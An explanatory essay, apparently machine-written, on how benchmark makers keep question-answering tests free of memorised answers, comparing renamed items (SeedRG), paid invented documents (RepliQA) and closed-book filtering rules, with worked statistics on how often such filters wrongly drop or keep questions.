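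Counting the wrong answers by type would help separate these causes. If a model mostly answers "Dubai", it is either relying on memory or using a leftover mention of Dubai in the passage. A text search could rule out a leftover mention. If its wrong answers are neither "Dubai" nor "Mars", poor reading or a faulty item is more likely. The prompt could also describe the passage as fictional and ask what happens in it, so that the model can answer without treating the passage as fact.

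Whether this willingness to follow the text matters depends on what the test is for. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions from documents, gives the example of an application that must answer from a given set of policy documents and not from other policies the model has memorised. Setting memory aside is part of that application's task, but it is a source of error in a test meant to measure only reading.

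### New names in an old reasoning structure

To test retrieval, Liu and colleagues propose SeedRG as an alternative to simply asking a model for new questions. SeedRG takes an item from an existing benchmark and replaces its names, so that nothing in the question is linked to the answer a model remembers.

SeedRG first extracts a reasoning graph, in which points are entities and lines are the relations between them. For example, one seed question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, so its graph links the band to the singer and the singer to a nationality. SeedRG keeps this structure but replaces each entity with another of the same type, consistently in the question, the answer and the supporting text. The band becomes Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh.

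The software then extracts the graph again and discards the item if the graph's structure has changed. Next, it gives a model the new question three times without the text. If any response contains the answer, the software tries other names. When a model instead wrote a new question from the same seed, the question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and the tested model immediately answered "Mexican".

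The table shows accuracy in percent on the original items and on the SeedRG versions. WikiHop is similar to HotpotQA, and QASC contains multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark and condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no documents | 50.0 → 1.4 | 45.9 → 13.5 | 31.1 → 4.1 |
| HotpotQA, correct documents | 83.8 → 43.2 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 81.1 → 51.4 |
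| WikiHop, no documents | 62.9 → 11.4 | 38.6 → 12.9 | 40.0 → 5.7 |
| WikiHop, correct documents | 82.9 → 57.1 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 81.4 → 57.1 |
| QASC, no documents | 75.0 → 14.0 | 82.0 → 17.0 | 77.0 → 16.0 |
| QASC, correct documents | 93.0 → 85.0 | 99.0 → 86.0 | 98.0 → 92.0 |

Closed-book accuracy fell in every case. The paper claims a reduction of at least 78%, but for Claude the reduction was about 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. The remaining scores on QASC may come mostly from guessing, since its questions have eight options and random choice would score 12.5%.

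Accuracy with the correct documents also fell, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that SeedRG preserves difficulty. Some decline is natural, because the models can no longer use their memory. But on the original HotpotQA items, GPT-5 answered 83.8% correctly with the documents and 50.0% without them. With the documents, it must therefore have correctly answered at least (0.838 − 0.500) / 0.500, or 68%, of the questions it could not answer from memory. On the SeedRG version, it answered only 43% correctly with the documents. The new items therefore seem to be harder or sometimes faulty, perhaps because a replacement made the text inconsistent, which a matching graph would not always reveal.

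Liu and colleagues also report that SeedRG separates good retrieval systems from poor ones more clearly. With GPT-5 on HotpotQA, four systems scored within 3 points of one another on the original items and 18 points apart on the new ones. With Claude, the range grew only from 9 to 11 points. Each set had only 70 to 100 questions, so a difference of 3 points is two or three questions.

### Documents that people were paid to invent

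*RepliQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier and much larger project in which people wrote the sources. It contains 17,954 documents with 89,770 question-answer pairs. A data company hired between 80 and 90 writers in India to invent articles of about 1,000 words on topics such as local news, company policies and folklore. The writers used random name generators to avoid real people and places. One article describes a ransomware attack on Greenfield University on 15 October 2023.

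Other workers read a summary of each document and wrote five questions about it, and a third group answered the questions from the full text. Because the question writers had not seen the documents, about 20% of the questions have no answer in the text, and the correct response to these is "unanswerable".

The researchers compared RepliQA with TriviaQA, whose documents come from Wikipedia and the wider web. They measured recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The RepliQA scores for models that were not given the documents cover only the questions that the documents answer.

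| Model | TriviaQA, with documents | TriviaQA, without | RepliQA, with documents | RepliQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |

Removing the documents made little difference to scores on TriviaQA, and GPT-4o did better without them. On RepliQA, removing them lowered every score sharply. The remaining scores mostly don't reflect correct answers, because a long reply can contain some of the right words by chance. Without documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the reference answer exactly only 0.02% of the time.

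Monteiro and colleagues also take the gap between the two benchmarks as a sign that models rely more on memory than on the supplied documents. This evidence is weaker because the benchmarks differ in other ways. For example, RepliQA's answers are often full sentences, which are harder to match word for word.

Some of the invented documents contain real knowledge. One question asks what the Banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "death" without seeing the document. Another asks what an invented Dr. Moreno said about sleep and mental health, and the model correctly answered that too little sleep raises the risk of depression and anxiety. A third question gives its answer away by asking what act the winner of an award for pogo-stick jumping performed. The instructions for writing questions may have encouraged this by requiring enough detail to identify the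 right document.

### When a model invents the text

A language model could invent such documents much more cheaply, but it would draw on its training text. Asked for a story about a lighthouse, it might well write about a storm, a shipwreck and a brave keeper. A tested model trained on the same stories could guess the plot without reading the document. The risk is probably greater if the two models are related. In the translation experiments, texts by the same model resembled one another even when their topics differed.

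An invented name can also belong to something real. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model made up a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen. When the tested model answered without the text, it named Vic Briggs, whom it associated with a real band also called The Echoes. The item therefore unintentionally tested whether a model would believe a false text.

Paying people to write documents does not guarantee that they will do so without a language model. The company told Monteiro and colleagues that its writers had used no language model for RepliQA. Yet 25 of the documents end with a note, such as "No conclusion provided as requested", saying that the user or the instructions asked for the conclusion to be left out. The researchers knew of no such instruction. About 130 other documents contain unfilled placeholders, including one for a random date after 1 September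 2023. Together these make up less than 1% of the collection, but they would include only the cases in which a writer forgot to remove such traces. An automatic detector could not determine how much of the text came from a model.

### Changing one detail at Carrow Point

Suppose again that Carrow Point is a real lighthouse and that the tested model has memorised its history. The table shows what happens when the benchmark's makers change one detail in the snippet.

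| Change | Question | Answer from memory | Can a model still guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 becomes 1947 | When did the keeper move the light? | 1931, now wrong | Very unlikely |
| Paris becomes Genoa | Which city did the lens come from? | Paris, now wrong | Unlikely |
| Carrow Point becomes Tarn Head | Which city did Tarn Head's lens come from? | None | Yes, Paris is a good guess |
| Ada Renwick becomes Maud Tilley | Why did Maud Tilley move the light? | None | Yes, bad weather is a good guess |

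Changing the answer in the snippet makes both the memorized answer and the obvious guess wrong, but a model that relies on its memory over the snippet will then fail even if it understands the text. Changing only the name of the lighthouse or the keeper avoids this conflict, but general knowledge about lighthouses still helps. A random year is the best choice here, because few readers would have a reason to doubt 1947 and it can't be inferred from the rest of the snippet.

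In symbols, let k be the share of questions a model can answer from memory and g the share of the rest that it can guess. Its closed-book accuracy is:

closed-book accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

With k = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the model would score 55%. New names can reduce k to zero, but the model would still score 10%. The makers can lower g only by choosing different questions or less predictable facts.

### What each method costs, and how long it lasts

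RepliQA's workers received 620 rupees per document: 400 for writing it, 150 for the questions and answers, and 70 for quality control. For the whole collection, that comes to about 11.1 million rupees, or roughly $130,000 at 2024 exchange rates, before the company's own charges. Each document took 1 to 1.5 hours, not counting research. By comparison, YourBench recreated seven MMLU subjects for less than $15.

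Even if a generator replaced the question writers, the answer writers and the quality checks, the cost per document would fall by only about a third, because most of the money goes to inventing the document. Shorter documents would probably save more, because a writer could invent many snippets as long as the Carrow Point one in the time it takes to write 1,000 words.

| Method | Source of the new answer | Main cost | When it stops working |
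|---|---|---|---|
| AntiLeakBench | A real change recorded in Wikidata | Preparing templates once, then computing | When a new model's cutoff passes the change |
| LastingBench | A false fact written by a model | Repeated use of a model on long texts | When models train on the altered version |
| SeedRG | New names chosen by a model | Repeated use of a small model, and a seed benchmark | When models train on that set of names |
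| RepliQA | A document written by a person | Wages | When models train on the released documents |

Benchmarks built from new facts become contaminated the fastest, because models can learn the facts from any newspaper even if nobody publishes the benchmark. AntiLeakBench's software can build a new set from the latest copy of Wikidata, but only if enough facts have changed since the model's cutoff. The benchmark's two basic sets contain 1,090 questions from 12 months and 819 from 15 months, or about 91 and 55 a month. At those rates, a test three months after a model's cutoff would have only about 160 to 270 questions, though covering more types of relation would yield more.

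Altered and invented facts don't appear in training text until the benchmark itself does. Fang and colleagues argue that their altered texts will be harder for models to memorise than the originals, because four models had a higher loss when fine-tuned on the altered texts. But the higher loss shows only that the altered texts were harder to predict. With enough repetition, a model could learn the false answers too.

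Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay leakage into training data by releasing RepliQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first part as leaked from late May 2024, before its release, because they had sent it to commercial models for testing. The schedule gave other researchers new material to test on. *Highlight & Summarize*, for instance, used the part released on 14 April 2025, which was then the newest. The last part appeared on 9 June 2025, so models with later cutoffs may have trained on the entire collection. The researchers ask developers not to train on it, but the licence does not forbid it.

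SeedRG is easier to renew because the software can put new names into the same seed question whenever an old set leaks. Liu and colleagues generated four versions of WikiHop this way and found that the retrieval systems' scores varied little between them.

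## Testing each question without its source

Telling a generator to use only its snippet does not guarantee that it will, but evaluators can run a closed-book check, in which they ask models each question without its source. A question fails if the models answer it correctly, whether because the generator added an outside fact or because the models had memorised the snippet.

Benchmark makers already use this check widely. In LastingBench, Fang and colleagues used it as one of their three signs of leakage, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping web-search questions that a model can answer without its search tools.

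When asked which city Carrow Point's lens came from, a model may guess Paris on some attempts and not on others, so a question like this may pass or fail. The result depends on how many models the evaluators ask, how many times they ask, and how many correct answers they tolerate.

### Three rules from 2026

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests whether AI systems can reason about case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from invented criminal, medical and financial investigations. A program creates the events and computes the answers, and language models write the prose. Before the main test, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried all 1,604 questions without the files. Arya dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly.

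The dropped questions were probably guessable, since the models can hardly have memorised newly invented cases, although Arya calls this check a contamination filter. Random guessing explains only some of the drops. In 392 of the questions, a model must choose one of six options, and if all three models had guessed at random on every one, the rule would have dropped about 29. General knowledge would help with others, such as questions about the order of events, since a laboratory result must come after the sample is collected. The check is therefore useful even when the source is new.

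FiscalQA Pro, a benchmark of French tax law, has a much stricter rule, which drops a question if any of eleven models gives the correct figure even once in four attempts without documents or web access. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre describe the benchmark in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026). Their rule extends one from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), Databricks' test on a century of US Treasury bulletins, which filtered questions with frontier models only. FiscalQA Pro asks for tax rates and thresholds that applied on a particular date. The standard rate of corporate tax, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and is now 25%, so a model that remembers only the current law will get the 2018 rate wrong. The final set has 209 scored questions, mostly about obscure figures.

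*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) keeps questions that models can answer without the source. Five models wrote most of its 3,266 four-option questions about wine, using facts that software had collected from public sources. During generation, a Claude model tried each question below expert level without the source fact. The software labelled the questions the model answered correctly and capped their share of the benchmark. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models later repeated the check on the whole set and flagged 1,601 questions, which Khudov kept as a separate subset.

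| Benchmark | Ability tested | Form of the answers | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | Reasoning over a long file | Several forms | Drop if two of three models are correct | 190 of 1,604 dropped |
| FiscalQA Pro | Finding the law for a given date | Exact figures | Drop if any of eleven models is correct in any of four attempts | 209 scored questions |
| OenoBench | Knowledge of wine | Four options | Label, cap and report separately | 1,601 of 3,266 labelled |

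Khudov first set OenoBench's cap at 25%, then raised it to 50% after comparing the panel with human reviewers. On a sample of 50 questions, the panel answered about 83% without the source facts, while reviewers with wine qualifications answered about 12%. Khudov concluded that the panel's results overestimate how many questions can be answered from general knowledge, and that a higher cap would keep questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

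The human reviewers' 12% is a poor reason to raise the cap. A closed-book check measures what models know, and people's ignorance of a fact doesn't make a model less likely to remember it. The 12% is also below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the reviewers presumably did not count guesses. Khudov tested 16 model configurations on the full benchmark, apparently without the source facts, and they scored between 53% and 84%, which suggests that the panel's results were not much too high. A better reason to raise the cap is that OenoBench tests knowledge of wine, so a model that remembers the answer should get credit.

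### False alarms and misses

A closed-book check can make two kinds of error. It can drop a good question because a model guessed correctly by luck, or keep a leaked one because the model failed to recall the answer on that attempt. Let p be the chance of a correct answer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least two of three models are correct = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

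chance that at least one of n attempts is correct = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a four-option question, guessing gives p = 0.25. A two-of-three rule drops such a question 9/64 + 1/64 = 15.6% of the time. If one model makes four attempts and a single correct answer is enough to drop the question, this rises to 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68.4%. With eleven models and 44 attempts, guessing alone would remove almost every four-option question.

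| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Dropped by a two-of-three rule | Dropped after four attempts by one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a guess among 100 plausible figures) | 0.03% | 3.9% |
| 16.7% (a guess among six options) | 7.4% | 51.8% |
| 20% (an answer the model sometimes recalls) | 10.4% | 59.0% |
| 25% (a guess among four options) | 15.6% | 68.4% |
| 90% (a well-memorised answer) | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

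The French rule is workable because its questions have open answers. A model that has to name an exact threshold in euros can be wrong in many more ways than one that chooses a letter. Models can still make informed guesses at open answers, though. If each model answers "Paris" in 40% of its attempts, RECON's rule would drop the lens question about 35% of the time, and the French rule would drop it almost always. Dropping it is right for a reading test, because a model that guesses well doesn't need the passage.

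The trade-off is that these tests can miss questions a model can answer from memory. A model that recalls an answer in 20% of its attempts has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of failing four times in a row. If three models each recall it that often and answer once, a two-of-three rule misses the question 90% of the time. The rule also keeps a question that one model always answers correctly if the other two never do.

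These figures assume that answers are independent, which is often unrealistic. Models trained on similar text tend to choose the same options. If three models always chose the same one, the false-alarm rate of a two-of-three rule on four options would rise from 15.6% to 25%. Repeated attempts by one model are also nearly identical when the sampling temperature is zero. Six of the eleven models in the French study were run at temperature zero, so each model's four attempts amounted to about one.

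Cymbler and colleagues argue that this makes their filter stricter, because a memorised answer would appear in all four attempts. That is true of a well-memorised answer, but a figure that a model would produce in only 20% of random samples is probably not its most likely answer, in which case it would never appear at temperature zero.

Their later results suggest that some questions with partly remembered answers passed the filter. When they tested the models again without documents, at least one model gave the correct figure for 37 of the 209 questions. They attribute this to random variation and to models working out the values, and rule out memorisation. However, GPT-5.5 alone gave the correct figure for 25 questions, or 12%. If a model has a 12% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will get all four attempts wrong 60% of the time, and the question will pass the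 filter. Unreliable recall could therefore explain the result equally well.

The prompt also affects the error rates. RECON's closed-book prompt instructs models to abstain unless they are confident, which reduces lucky guesses but can hide uncertain knowledge. A prompt that forbids outside knowledge would make the check useless, because a model may then withhold answers it could have given from memory, as GPT-5 mini did in Chen and colleagues' study.

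For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can shuffle the options, ask several times and require more than one correct answer before rejecting a question. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that assist scientists, drops a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer it correctly. With four options, two models guessing at random would both be right one time in 16. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tries eight random orders and rejects a question after five or more correct answers, which random guessing would produce only 2.7% of the time. But this rule misses more leaks. If a model recalls the answer in 20% of attempts and otherwise guesses, it is right 40% of the time, and the rule would reject the question in only 17% of cases.

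### Filtering with the models under test

Ovcharov studied a related check, which hides the question and shows only the four options, using an official bank of 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct option 38.3% of the time, apparently because some options read more like real law than others. After Ovcharov dropped the questions that Haiku could answer this way, 8,128 remained, and Haiku scored 20.4% on them.

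That is below the 25% expected from guessing. The filter removed questions on which Haiku's preferred option was correct and kept many on which it was wrong. Models that more often chose the same options as Haiku also tended to lose more accuracy from the filter, but the correlation was moderate (0.58 across eleven models, excluding one that almost always answered A).

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar problem with older language tests. The researchers filtered test sets with several models in turn, and the ranking of the tested models depended on which model they used as the filter. They warn that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for a model that shares its pretrained base with the filter.

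The bias can arise in a reading test even without guessing. Suppose two models read equally well. Each correctly answers 95% of the questions it has memorised and 80% of the rest. Each has memorised 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions, with no overlap. If the evaluators filter with only one model, 800 questions remain. That model scores 80%, while the other has memorised 200 of these questions and scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 95, or about 84%. If they filter with both, 600 questions remain and both models score 80%.

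A fair filter should therefore include every model in the comparison, as the French one largely did. RECON's filter used only three of the eight models that Arya tested with the full case files. Any handicap was too small to change the leader, because GPT-5.1, one of the filter models, still had the highest overall score.

Including every model in the filter doesn't make the remaining questions representative. The French set leaves out well-known tax rates because models remember them. The eleven models' average closed-book score of 3.0% therefore results mainly from the filter, as Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't show how much French tax law the models know. The filter does make the comparison with retrieval easier to interpret. The same models averaged 98.3% when a search system found the right version of the law for them, and memory can explain very little of that score.

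### Models that did not take part

A question that the panel cannot answer may be easy for a model outside it. GPT-5.6 took no part in Ovcharov's filtering, yet it chose the correct option for 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the question itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov added later, scored 49.3%. The other ten models in the first test did little or no better than their letter preferences would predict, so the leak mainly affected the strongest models.

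Ovcharov checked whether the strong models had memorised the examination and found no evidence that this explained their scores. The models seem to have recognised legally plausible answers. Questions about obscure figures may be safer, because a stronger model cannot easily infer the figures. Flagship models released after *OfficeQA Pro* was created answered less than 5% of its questions from memory. After the filtering, a Qwen model in the French panel became unavailable, and its larger replacement answered no more than about 1% of the questions without documents.

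Different companies' models also seem to know many of the same facts. The models tested on OenoBench averaged 32.6 points higher on the questions the panel had flagged than on the rest. Difficulty explains part of this gap, since the flagged questions include nearly all the entry-level ones and few of the expert ones. But the average gap was still between 25 and 32 points within each of the three higher levels, and models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, which were not on the panel, also showed the gap. A panel can therefore find many, but not all, of the questions whose answers other models will know.

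A later model may also learn the answers from the published benchmark or new web pages. No check can prevent this, but evaluators can repeat the check for each new model, remove the questions it answers correctly without the source, and recalculate older models' scores on the remaining set. This shrinks the benchmark. If each new model answers 5% of the remaining questions this way, about 60% of the original set will be left after ten models.

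*FDARxBench* (2026), a test on official drug labels, avoids this drawback by reporting closed-book answers as a separate condition. Models answer with no label, with the full label, and with passages selected by a search system. This shows how much the documents add to a model's score, and adding a new model requires only its own closed-book run. However, two models with equal gains may not read equally well, because a model that already answers most questions correctly without the label has less room to improve.

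### What a passed check leaves open

A closed-book check can underestimate leakage, because a model may fail to answer a question even when the fact was in its training text, as Pythia's results on TriviaQA showed. A fact that the model cannot recall unaided can still affect a reading test, because part of a passage may help the model recall the rest.

Testing questions without their source also favours faulty ones. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. If the check removes half of the other 970 and none of the 30, the faulty share rises from 3% to 5.8%. Evaluators therefore need to test the questions with the source as well. When Cymbler and colleagues supplied the correct version of each law, the models averaged 99.1%, so few of their questions can be faulty.

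OenoBench shows what a strict filter would do to a test of factual knowledge, which is meant to measure recall. Before its final clean-up, the benchmark had 3,329 questions, and all 16 configurations got the same 97 wrong. A rule like the French one would keep only those 97, even with a single attempt per model. Khudov reviewed them and removed 54 as defective and nine as doubtful, which would leave 34 valid questions.
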